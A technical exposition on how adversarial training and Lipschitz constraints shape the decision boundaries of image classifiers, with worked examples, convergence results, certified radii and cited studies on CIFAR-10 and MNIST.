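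The description is less explicit for functions that may jump, such as the indicator of a decision region. A best walk may have to put all its probability on a single point, which no density can represent, so walks can generally approach the maximum but not reach it.

Bungert and Schmitt hope to use the formula for a new training algorithm, which they leave to future work. For the ordinary total variation, a similar dual formula led to the primal-dual methods of image processing, which alternately improve the image and the dual variable and have convergence proofs. The analogous method here would alternately improve the classifier and the adversary's walks. Such proofs rely on convexity, which would again hold for u as a free function but not for the weights of a network.

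## Why the effect depends on the data distribution

The data-weighted perimeter counts examples near the decision boundary, so it penalizes a boundary more where data are dense than where they are sparse. A Lipschitz constraint does not depend on density. With adversarial training, the same perturbation budget can leave one classifier unchanged and make another nearly useless on one of its classes, depending on how the two classes are distributed around the boundary.

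### The best threshold on a line

Suppose the input is a single number and the classifier predicts class 1 from t upwards. Write p₀ and p₁ for the two class densities. The adversary succeeds on class-0 examples above t − ε and on class-1 examples below t + ε. Moving t slightly to the right rescues the class-0 examples at t − ε and gives up the class-1 examples at t + ε. At the best threshold the two effects balance:

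p₀(t − ε) = p₁(t + ε)

With ε = 0, this is the usual condition for the boundary of a Bayes classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (García Trillos and Murray, 2020) derived the version with an adversary, and *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proved that it holds for every budget wherever the densities are continuous. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the worst threshold can satisfy it too. A classifier that always predicts the same class may also beat every threshold, so one still has to compare the risks.

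Differentiating the condition with respect to ε shows where the boundary goes first. Let p = p₀ + p₁ be the total density. At ε = 0,

dt/dε = −p′(t) / (p₁′(t) − p₀′(t))

The denominator is positive at an ordinary Bayes boundary, because class 1's density is overtaking class 0's there. The boundary therefore moves towards lower total density, where fewer examples lie within the adversary's reach. It moves further for a given ε if the two densities cross at a shallow angle, because a large shift then adds little ordinary error. In the earlier example with two overlapping uniform classes, the boundary likewise moved from 2 to 2 + ε because class 0 ends at 2, where the total density drops from 5/12 to 1/6.

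If the total density is flat, adversarial training has no region of lower density to move the boundary toward. Frank gives an example with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, where class 1 has probability 1/4 below zero and 3/4 above it. Only a threshold of 0 minimizes the ordinary error. But for any ε up to 1/3, all thresholds between −ε and ε have the same adversarial risk, so adversarial training could return any of them. At ε = 0.3 that risk is 0.475, while the ordinary error ranges from 0.25 for a threshold of 0 to 0.325 for thresholds of ±0.3.

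### Two Gaussians

Let class 0 be Gaussian with mean −1 and class 1 Gaussian with mean +1, both with variance 1, and let w₀ and w₁ be their frequencies. Taking logarithms in the balance condition leaves a linear equation in t, with the solution

t = ln(w₀/w₁) / (2(1 − ε)) for ε < 1

If the classes are equally frequent, the best threshold stays at 0 for every budget below 1, because the total density has zero slope there. The Bayes classifier is then also the most robust classifier, so robustness doesn't reduce accuracy.

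With frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, the result is very different.

| ε | Best threshold | Accuracy, common class | Accuracy, rare class | Overall accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 95.5% | 62.1% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 97.3% | 53.0% | 88.4% | 84.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 99.1% | 35.0% | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| 0.75 | 2.77 | 99.99% | 3.8% | 80.8% | 80.0% |

Between ε = 0 and ε = 0.5, overall accuracy drops by only 2.5 percentage points, but accuracy on the rare class drops by 27.

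When the classifier is a threshold, the adversary's best attack moves every class-0 example right by ε and every class-1 example left by ε. Training against this attack is therefore equivalent to ordinary classification with class means at −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε. As the means get closer, an input's position gives less information about its class, so the class frequencies matter more and the best classifier predicts the common class more often. At ε = 0.5, keeping the original threshold of 0.69 gives a robust accuracy of 79.2%, which is worse than always predicting the common class.

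Frank observes that the boundary often stays within ε of the Bayes boundary, and proves this in two cases. In the first, the total density is uniform on an interval. In the second, the classes do not overlap and the total density is continuous and positive on an interval. Frank extends the observation to Gaussians with unequal frequencies, but only for small ε. In the example above, the threshold moves by 0.69·ε/(1 − ε), which exceeds ε once ε is above 0.31.

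Unequal variances have a similar effect even when the frequencies are equal. García Trillos and Murray take class 1 with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class 0 with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 between −2.57 and 1.24. As the budget grows, both ends of this interval move outwards because the total density falls in both directions. The initial speed, by the paper's formula, is 2.6 on the left and only 0.73 on the right, because the two densities cross at a much shallower angle on the left. García Trillos and Murray proved that, under mild conditions on the densities, following such equations from the Bayes classifier gives the optimal classifier for all budgets up to some positive limit.

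### Narrow strips and sudden jumps

Beyond that limit, parts of the decision region can vanish. Frank proved that, when the data have a density on the line, at least one best region consists of intervals longer than 2ε, separated by gaps longer than 2ε. In a shorter interval, every class-1 example lies within ε of an end, so the adversary can push it out. Removing the interval therefore adds no errors under attack and may prevent some on class-0 examples. If the data fill an interval and both classes are possible everywhere in it, the number of pieces never increases as ε grows.

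A piece can be large when it disappears. In another of Frank's examples, on the interval from −1 to 1, class 1 has density (1 − x)/3 and class 0 has density (1 + x)/6. For small ε, the best classifier predicts class 1 below (1 + ε)/3, so the boundary moves right as ε grows. When ε reaches 0.22, always predicting class 1 becomes the better choice, and the share of class-0 examples classified correctly drops from about half to zero.

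Two classifiers can also have the same adversarial risk but different ordinary accuracy. Suppose class 0 has density 1/5 within 1/4 of zero, and class 1 has density 3/5 on the rest of the interval. With ε = 0.15, always predicting class 1 minimizes the adversarial risk and gives an ordinary error of 10%. Labelling the stretch from −0.1 to 0.1 as class 0 lowers the ordinary error to 6%. The adversarial risk stays at 10%, because a perturbation of size ε can move any class-0 example out of the stretch but can't move any class-1 example into it. Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training may therefore be recoverable without reducing robustness.

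### Boundary length weighted by density

In higher dimensions, the decision boundary is a curve or surface, so its shape matters as well as its position. If the densities are continuous and ε is small, the examples at risk on the two sides of a smooth boundary have a total probability of about ε·(p₀ + p₁) per unit of length. The data-weighted perimeter is then close to the boundary's length weighted by the total density p = p₀ + p₁.

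In high dimensions, the density of data near the boundary matters more than the boundary's length. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) lists bounds on how much standard Gaussian data can lie close to various boundaries. For any ball, the probability that a point lies within a small distance r of the surface is at most a constant times r, and the constant doesn't depend on the dimension d or the size of the ball. For a fixed r, the bound grows like d^(1/4) for general convex sets and like m for arbitrary combinations of m half-spaces.

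This approximation fixes a region and lets ε shrink, but the best region changes with ε, so the approximation does not show what the best regions approach. In *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, Leon Bungert and Kerrek Stinson proved a stronger result: the data-weighted perimeter Gamma-converges to boundary length weighted by total density when the densities are continuous. They assume a bounded input space in which the total density stays above some positive constant. Gamma-convergence is a notion of convergence for objectives, designed so that minimisers converge too. It requires that whenever regions approach a region A as ε shrinks, their penalties do not settle below the limiting penalty of A, and that for at least one such sequence of regions the penalties approach that limit.

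This dependence matters when there are many Bayes classifiers. Suppose both labels are equally likely throughout some part of the input space, so the boundary can cross it anywhere with the same ordinary error. Bungert and Stinson showed that, under an extra smoothness condition, the adversarially optimal regions approach a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted boundary length, which favors a short boundary through sparse data.

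The extra smoothness condition matters when densities jump. In one of their examples, on the interval from −2 to 2, class 0 has density 3/16 below −1, class 1 has density 5/16 above 1, and both have density 2/16 in between. Every threshold from −1 to 1 has an ordinary error of 0.25. The limiting perimeter is 3/16 at −1 and 4/16 at all the others, so the selection rule would give −1. But a boundary gets the lower penalty only if it moves at least ε below −1, and the class-0 examples it then mislabels raise the risk by more than the lower penalty reduces it. Direct calculation gives an adversarial risk of 0.25 + 0.25ε for every threshold between −1 + ε and 1 − ε, and 0.25 + 0.31ε at −1. Adversarial training therefore does not select the threshold with the smallest limiting perimeter, so the smoothness condition must fail in this example.

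*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea of selection to neural networks. In its analysis, adversarial training with a very small ℓ∞ budget selects a Bayes classifier that balances accuracy, complexity and the average ℓ1 norm of its gradients. Such a small budget hardly changes the objective, but it can determine which classifier is selected among those with the same ordinary loss. Because an ℓ1 penalty favours gradients with few nonzero entries, this would explain an odd observation about a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet. As the budget shrinks towards zero, the network's saliency map (a picture of its gradient with respect to each pixel) approaches a sparse image, yet ordinary training, with a budget of exactly zero, gives a noisy one.

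### Curvature

A curved boundary moves even when the data are spread evenly. Suppose the classifier predicts class 1 inside a disc of radius r. The adversary can reach class-0 examples out to radius r + ε and class-1 examples in to radius r − ε. The outer circle is longer, so more class-0 examples are exposed. With densities that depend only on the distance from the centre, the balance condition becomes

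p₀(r + ε)·(r + ε) = p₁(r − ε)·(r − ε)

For example, let the inputs be uniform on a disc of radius 2, and let the probability of class 1 fall linearly from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 within radius 1. With an adversary of budget ε, the condition for the best radius r simplifies to r(1 − r) = ε(1 + ε), which gives 0.94 at ε = 0.05, 0.87 at ε = 0.1 and 0.78 at ε = 0.15. At ε ≈ 0.18, the best disc still has a radius of 0.70, but predicting class 0 everywhere becomes better than any disc. The classifier then never predicts class 1, even though a third of the data belongs to that class and the budget is less than a fifth of the original radius.

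García Trillos and Murray derived the general rule for Euclidean perturbations. Let ν be the direction pointing out of the decision region and κ the curvature of its boundary, which is 1/r for a circle of radius r. As ε increases from zero, the boundary moves outwards at speed

−(∂p/∂ν + κp) / (∂(p₀ − p₁)/∂ν)

The first term in the numerator is the drift towards lower density, as in the one-dimensional case. The second moves the boundary inward where it bulges out and outward where it is dented, more strongly where data are dense. The denominator measures how quickly class 0 overtakes class 1 as one leaves the region. It is large where the classes are clearly distinct, so the boundary there barely moves.

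Without the drift and the denominator, this would be mean curvature flow, with ε as time. In that flow, each point of a surface moves at a speed equal to its curvature, which reduces surface area as fast as possible. García Trillos and Murray showed that adding ε times the weighted boundary length to the ordinary error moves the Bayes boundary at the same initial speed as adversarial training does. Their result for larger ε assumes that the evolving boundary stays smooth, which they did not prove.

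In *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) proved that a modified training scheme converges to a density-weighted curvature flow. The scheme starts from the Bayes classifier and solves a sequence of problems. Each problem penalises the region's perimeter and any change from the previous region, with a larger penalty for changes farther from the previous boundary. Without this distance weighting, the scheme would never leave a smooth starting region when ε is small. In the limit, the true labels affect only the starting region, so the flow keeps smoothing the boundary regardless of the resulting error. Standard adversarial training has no such sequence of steps and compares every candidate with the true labels. The theorem therefore supports the geometric picture but doesn't describe how a network trains.

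### How far the boundary can move

If the budget ε is small, the best robust region should be close to the Bayes region. Early results measured closeness by the volume on which the two regions disagree, which can be tiny even if one region has a long thin spike. The Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a point in either region to the other region, is stricter. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, proved convergence in this distance on any bounded part of the space. The earlier work gave a rate of ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions, which is nearly useless for images because it equals 0.9985 when ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image.

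Morris and colleagues replaced this with exponents that do not depend on the dimension. The distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners, or a constant times ε if it is smoother. They assume that the densities are continuous and that one class's lead over the other grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

The proof of the bounds is by contradiction. It starts with a best robust region that extends beyond the Bayes region by a distance D, and removes a ball of radius r, plus a margin of ε, from the protruding part. Class 0 is more likely than class 1 there, by an amount proportional to D, so the cut removes errors. It also exposes class-1 examples around the hole to attack, which adds errors of relative size about 2εd/r. If D is larger than a constant times εd/r, the cut lowers the risk, so the region was not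 the best one. Near a corner, the ball's radius can be at most about D, so D is at most of order √(εd). Along a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits, so D is at most of order εd. In both cases, the dimension d now affects the constant factor instead of the exponent of ε.

A corner shows why √ε is probably the best possible rate there. Suppose class 1 occupies a right-angled wedge. Rounding off the tip at scale r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces the boundary-length term by about εr. The removed piece has area of order r², and class 1's lead in it is of order r, so the added error is of order r³. The reduction and the added error balance when r is of order √ε. With ε = 0.01, corners can recede by about 0.1 and smooth stretches by about 0.01, up to constant factors.

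Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar scale when they studied how well any method can do on the hardest distribution in a broad class. Let η(x) be the probability of class 1 at x, and let β measure its smoothness, with β = 1 for a Lipschitz function. Suppose η crosses 1/2 and returns within a stretch of width h. A classifier that ignores the crossing adds an ordinary error of order h^(β+1). A classifier that follows it adds an adversarial error of order ε, the perturbation budget, because inputs within ε of the new boundary can be pushed across it. Following the crossing therefore reduces the total error only if h exceeds about ε^(1/(β+1)). For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this width is about 0.1, so a good robust classifier smooths over details up to about ten times as wide as the perturbation budget.

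Their rates measure adversarial risk in excess of the ordinary Bayes error. A second parameter, α, describes how rarely the labels are close to a coin toss: the probability that η lies within s of 1/2 is at most a constant times s^α. With n training examples, the smallest achievable excess is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ < 1

If αβ > 1, the second term is ε. The first term is the usual error from learning from a sample. The second does not depend on n, and for the hardest distributions it remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. If smoothness differs between directions, an average of the smoothness values determines the first term, but the roughest direction alone determines the second.

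Zhang and colleagues also proved that one classifier can't always achieve both the best ordinary rate and the best robust rate. In one dimension with β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = n^(−1/2), the best excess adversarial risk is of order n^(−3/8). It rises to n^(−1/3) for methods that must also have the best ordinary rate. The conflict is mild, since the two rates differ by a factor of 1.8 at a million examples, ignoring constants.

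### What a finite sample leaves open

Most of the geometric results concern the true densities, but training uses a finite sample. Suppose any two training points with different labels are at least 2ε apart. Let the class-1 decision region be the union of the open ε-balls around the class-1 training points. Each class-1 ball lies inside this region and no class-0 ball overlaps it, so the adversarial training risk is zero.

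This classifier is useless on new data, since it assigns class 0 to every input farther than ε from all class-1 training points. But it minimizes the adversarial zero-one objective just as well as a sensible classifier with zero risk. A boundary that runs between the ε-balls around the training points has zero data-weighted perimeter, however long and ragged it is.

Image data satisfy the separation condition easily. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is more than three times 2ε, which is about 0.063 for the common budget of ε = 8/255.

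With enough data, the balls overlap and the gaps close. Morris and colleagues proved that their rates also hold for the sample version of the problem when n is at least roughly ε^(−3d/2) for Lipschitz boundaries and ε^(−2d) for smoother ones. For ε = 0.1 in ten dimensions, that means about 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples. They expect about ln(1/ε)/ε^d examples, enough to put one in every ε-ball, to suffice for smoother boundaries, but that is still more than 20 billion. Their theorem also requires both classes to have a density above some positive constant everywhere in the region. Bungert and Stinson, who avoided this assumption, called it unreasonable for classification because it means that the classes are entirely mixed.

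For images, a network's behaviour between the perturbation balls around the training images depends on the architecture and the optimiser. One failure is robust overfitting, which Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described in 2020. On CIFAR-10 and several other image datasets, robust error on the training set kept falling during adversarial training, but robust error on the test set reached a minimum and then rose by several percentage points. Stopping training at that minimum improved robust test error about as much as most refinements of adversarial training proposed by then.

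The union of balls shows that such overfitting is possible, but it describes the networks poorly. A classifier that recognises only the surroundings of its training points would lose nearly all its accuracy on clean test images, and the networks did not. Later remedies also suggest a more complicated cause. Dongxian Wu and colleagues reduced the overfitting in 2020 without adding data, by training against small worst-case changes to the network's weights as well as to its inputs. Zekai Wang and colleagues reduced it in 2023 by adding millions of generated images, which is still far too few to put one in every ε-ball of a 3,072-dimensional space. The extra images probably help by changing what the network learns between the data points. By 2024, the best robust accuracy that Frank could cite for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 71%, while ordinary training exceeded 99% on clean images.

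### Changing the inputs and keeping their meaning

If the effect depends on where the data lie, moving the data should change robustness even when the task stays the same. Gavin Weiguang Ding and colleagues tested this in 2019 with two transformations that leave images recognisable. They blurred MNIST digits by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, and increased the saturation of CIFAR-10 images by pushing pixel values towards 0 or 1. They trained new networks on each version of a dataset and tested them on images transformed the same way, with the perturbation budget fixed at 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

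Ordinary networks reached similar clean accuracy on all versions of the data, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. It fell as the digits became blurrier and rose as the colours became more saturated.

The adversary's budget is a distance, so an invertible transformation that changes the distances between inputs also changes how much the adversary can do. The ordinary Bayes error stays the same, because a classifier can undo the transformation first. In the Gaussian example with class frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, doubling every input while keeping ε = 0.5 has the same effect as halving the budget, which raises the best classifier's accuracy on the rare class from 35% to 53%.

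Saturation and blurring change some distances more than others, so no single change of budget can compensate for them. At full saturation every pixel is 0 or 1, and a classifier can defeat any ℓ∞ attack with a budget below 0.5 by rounding each pixel to the nearer value. Robustness then requires no loss of accuracy, although full saturation discards some information. Blurring makes attacks easier by reducing contrast. A white stroke one pixel wide on a black background has brightness 1, but averaging over squares of five by five pixels reduces this to 0.2, and an adversary with a budget of 0.3 can then erase the stroke.

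## Lipschitz constraints

Unlike adversarial training, a Lipschitz constraint limits the slope of the score over the whole input space and gives a guarantee that anyone can compute for a new input. The constraint by itself does not rule out any decision region, so its effect on the decision boundary is easy to overestimate.

### Global and local constants

A score function f is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

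The smallest such L is the global Lipschitz constant, and it depends on the norm. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, it equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in the domain. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this standard result for the Euclidean norm. For other norms, the constant uses the dual norm of the gradient. The score 3x₁ − x₂ has constant 4 for ℓ∞ perturbations and about 3.16 for ℓ2.

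A local Lipschitz constant at x with radius r only has to satisfy the inequality between x and the points within r of it, so it can be much smaller than the global constant.

### The certificate

If f is L-Lipschitz, a perturbation δ changes the score by at most L‖δ‖. The score therefore keeps its sign, and the predicted class stays the same, whenever

‖δ‖ < |f(x)| / L

The right-hand side is the certificate, or certified radius. In the running example, 3x₁ − x₂ equals 0.8 at (0.5, 0.7), so the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The earlier attack flipped this prediction with a budget of 0.25, which exceeds that radius.

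For a linear score, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, but for other scores it can be much smaller than that distance. For example, the score 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x) is positive everywhere, so no perturbation changes the class. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, which gives a certified radius of about 0.1.

With several classes, a network outputs a vector of scores and predicts the class with the highest one. If this vector is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, the gap between two of its entries can shrink at a rate of √2·L, because one entry can fall while the other rises. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting radius:

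(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L)

With L = 1, a gap of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.141, or 36/255, which is a common choice in this literature. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a sharper check with a separate constant for each class other than the predicted one. The prediction is certified at radius ε if the gap between the predicted class and every other class exceeds that other class's constant times ε.

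A certified prediction is stable but can still be wrong, so the usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a given budget. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under any actual attack. Computing the exact value is NP-hard in general, so *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses the certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks as a conservative substitute.

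### Networks with a known bound

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute because the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. In the ℓ2 norm, a linear layer's constant is the spectral norm (largest singular value) of its weight matrix, and ReLU's constant is 1. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, so every layer, and therefore the whole network, is approximately 1-Lipschitz.

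The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. *CLIP* (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the absolute value |x|, whose constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and has spectral norm √2. The output layer adds the two results and also has norm √2, so the product is 2. Ten such networks in a row still compute |x|, but the bound is now 1,024. The bound assumes that each layer stretches its input as much as possible, which cannot happen here because one of the two ReLUs is always off.

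Errors in the individual constants also multiply. Earlier work gave the sigmoid activation a Lipschitz constant of 1, which Luo and colleagues correct to 1/4. Over four sigmoid layers, the wrong value makes the bound 256 times too large.

Dividing each layer of the |x| network by √2 lowers the bound to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2, which has half the slope the constraint allows. Stacking many such layers leaves very small margins. One solution is to use layers that preserve the length of their input, such as orthogonal matrices, which only rotate and reflect, and GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs within small groups. If the first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and an output layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 recovers |x|. Each layer and the function as a whole then have Lipschitz constant 1.

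Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal as it updates them. One approach adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which makes them only approximately orthogonal. Another computes W from unrestricted parameters θ, for example as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for every θ. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead moves each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, using an approximation of the exponential that takes little compute and a correction after each pass through the data. It also replaces convolutions with shifts of the image, because a small single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

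Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded input space, because they multiply functions of the input together. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Every decision region remains available

A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the score can change, but a 1-Lipschitz score can still produce any decision region, however ragged. For any region, let s(x) be the signed distance from x to the boundary, positive inside the region and negative outside. This function is 1-Lipschitz because moving x by some amount changes s(x) by at most that amount. Its sign gives the original classifier, except possibly on the boundary.

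*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument and adds a simpler one for neural networks. If g is L-Lipschitz, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz and gives the same predictions, so it has the same accuracy and adversarial examples. In the paper's experiments, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. Another learned a boundary shaped like the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake, a fractal.

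The signed distance s(x) also gives the best possible certificates for its boundary. Any 1-Lipschitz score f with the same boundary satisfies |f(x)| ≤ |s(x)|, since f is zero on the boundary and can grow no faster than the distance from it. Under this constraint, a point can have a large margin only if it is far from the boundary, so training with a loss that rewards large margins favours boundaries far from the data.

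### The loss and its temperature

Suppose there are two training points, at −0.2 with label −1 and at +0.2 with label +1. Their margins add up to f(0.2) − f(−0.2), which is at most 0.4L. The logistic loss is convex, so the average loss is lowest when both margins are 0.2L. It is then 0.598 for L = 1 and 0.127 for L = 10. The boundary is at 0 in both cases, and the zero-one loss is zero for any positive L.

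With more points, L can affect the boundary. Suppose 90% of the examples have label −1, split evenly between −0.2 and +0.2, and the other 10% are at 0 with label +1. The 1-Lipschitz score 0.1 − |x| classifies every example correctly, but its margins are small, so its average logistic loss is 0.644. The 1-Lipschitz score with the lowest loss, 0.307, equals −2.02 at 0 and −2.22 at ±0.2. It predicts −1 everywhere, so it misclassifies the minority. The best score becomes positive at 0 only when L exceeds 5·ln 17 ≈ 14.2. If the minority makes up 1% of the examples, this threshold rises to 26.4.

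If ε is below 0.1, the balls around the three locations are disjoint, so the best classifiers under adversarial training with the zero-one loss get every example right, however rare this minority is. In contrast, minimizing the logistic loss under a Lipschitz constraint trades margins off against each other, so the result also depends on how many examples are on each side.

Changing L is equivalent to rescaling the input to the loss. Béthune and colleagues train with φ(τ·y·f(x)), where φ is the logistic loss and τ is a positive constant they call the temperature, though many other authors divide by the temperature instead. If f ranges over all 1-Lipschitz functions, τf ranges over all τ-Lipschitz ones, so a 1-Lipschitz constraint with τ = 10 is the same as a 10-Lipschitz constraint with the ordinary loss. The strength of a 1-Lipschitz constraint therefore depends on the loss. Béthune and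 colleagues attribute part of these networks' reputation for low accuracy to the default τ = 1. With tuned loss parameters, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Very small values of τ are harmful because they make the logistic loss almost linear in the margin. Training then maximises the average margin and may misclassify some examples to enlarge the margins of others. Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier can have an error arbitrarily close to one half even if the two classes do not overlap.

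Rescaling the score after training has no such effect. It multiplies f and L by the same factor, so the boundary and every certificate stay the same. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) compared the two operations by tuning each for the best calibration, the closest match between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy. For a trained 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, the best factor was about 1.85. When a new network was trained for each L, the best L was about 32. Training with a larger L had let the network learn a more accurate classifier, which rescaling cannot do.

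Their results depend strongly on the choice of L. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 budgets on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| L during training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, budget 36/255 | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

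The network with the tightest constraint, L = 1, is not the most robust, because it underfits. At L = 128, the network correctly classifies a third of the test images under an attack with a budget of 0.5, but fewer than 1% have a certificate for a budget less than a third as large. Either the attack misses many adversarial examples or, more plausibly, the certificates greatly understate this network's robustness.

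### Reach and guarantee

For separable training data, adversarial training and a Lipschitz constraint can accept exactly the same decision regions. If a 1-Lipschitz score f is trained with the hinge loss max(0, ε − y·f(x)), the training loss is zero only if every margin y·f(x) is at least ε, which puts every example on the correct side of the boundary and at least ε from it. Conversely, the signed distance to any such boundary is a 1-Lipschitz score with zero loss. The same regions have zero adversarial training error at budget ε, if the adversary can only move examples by strictly less than ε. They include the useless classifier from the previous section, which predicts class 1 only near its class-1 training points. The Lipschitz constraint therefore does not determine where the boundary runs between the training points, even though it applies everywhere.

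With a Lipschitz constraint, one evaluation of the network on any input, including a new image, gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change. Adversarial training gives no such radius, because it only lowers an approximate worst-case loss around the training examples. An adversarially trained network may be robust at a new input, but one can only test this with known attacks or verify it with a separate method that usually requires a lot of computation.

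Without a constraint, the logistic loss tends to make the score steeper throughout training. If two examples with opposite labels lie a distance D apart and both have margin m, then the score's Lipschitz constant L must be at least 2m/D. Béthune and colleagues use this bound to show that L goes to infinity whenever the training loss goes to zero. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed around 99%. Adversarial training does not prevent this growth if the data remain separable under attack, as in the linear case.

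A global constraint forbids steep slopes even where they would do no harm. Suppose the score is 5 for x ≥ 0.1 and −5 for x ≤ −0.1, with a straight line in between. For data at ±0.2, no perturbation of up to 0.1 can raise the loss. But the global Lipschitz constant is 50, so the certified radius at the data points is 5/50 = 0.1, half the true distance to the boundary. The local constant at either data point with radius 0.2 is 25, which certifies the full 0.2.

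### Local smoothness and separated classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used local constants to argue that robustness need not cost accuracy. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For two classes, they define

f(x) = (distance from x to class −1 − distance from x to class +1) / (2r)

At an input from class +1, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. On the other class, it is at most −1. Each distance is 1-Lipschitz, so f is 1/r-Lipschitz, and the certificate is at least r at every data point. This classifier is perfectly accurate, and no perturbation smaller than r can change its prediction at a data point. Yang and colleagues state the result for local Lipschitz constants, but the two-class function also satisfies the bound globally.

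The CIFAR-10 distance given earlier comes from their measurements on four image datasets. For the other three, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between a test image and a training image with a different label was 0.812 for MNIST, 0.224 for a subset of ImageNet and 0.110 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. All of these are more than twice the usual attack budgets. The measurements exclude a few training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, which no Lipschitz function can fit exactly.

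The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it. Its formula uses distances to all possible inputs of a class, which nobody has. With only the training images, the formula becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each image the label of the closest training image and does poorly on photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a sample does not prove separation in the distribution, and attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to training methods that generalise badly. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced the gap between robust training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43 to 26 percentage points for one version of TRADES.

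Yang and colleagues also estimated local Lipschitz constants by searching the ball around each test image for the largest ratio of output change to input change. On CIFAR-10, the average was 426 after ordinary training, 95 with the local linearity regulariser, 29 with a gradient penalty, 26 with adversarial training and 13 with a strong TRADES penalty. They concluded that the more robust methods also produce the smoothest networks. The gradient penalty is an exception on this dataset. Its network was almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one but had only half the robust accuracy, which is possible because a small local constant does not ensure robustness if the margins are also small.

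These estimates are lower bounds on the local Lipschitz constant because the search can miss the steepest direction. They therefore cannot serve as certificates, which require an upper bound.

### Searching for the worst pair

One can also penalise the Lipschitz constant during training instead of building it into the network. CLIP, the method of Bungert, Raab and colleagues, adds λ times an estimate of the global constant to the loss. It keeps a set of input pairs and moves both members of each pair by gradient ascent to increase

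|f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

The penalty uses the largest ratio in the set. This is a min-max problem like adversarial training, but the adversary can search the whole input space and ignores the labels. In the paper's analysis, as λ goes to zero, the solutions approach a perfect fit to the data with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, provided they converge and such a fit exists. As λ goes to infinity, they approach a constant function. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CLIP made networks more robust to noise and attacks than a penalty on the weights did.

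Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation searches near the data instead. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, looks for the perturbation r of each input x that maximises the ratio of output change to input change, and adds the penalty

max(0, |f(x) − f(x + r)| / ‖r‖ − K)

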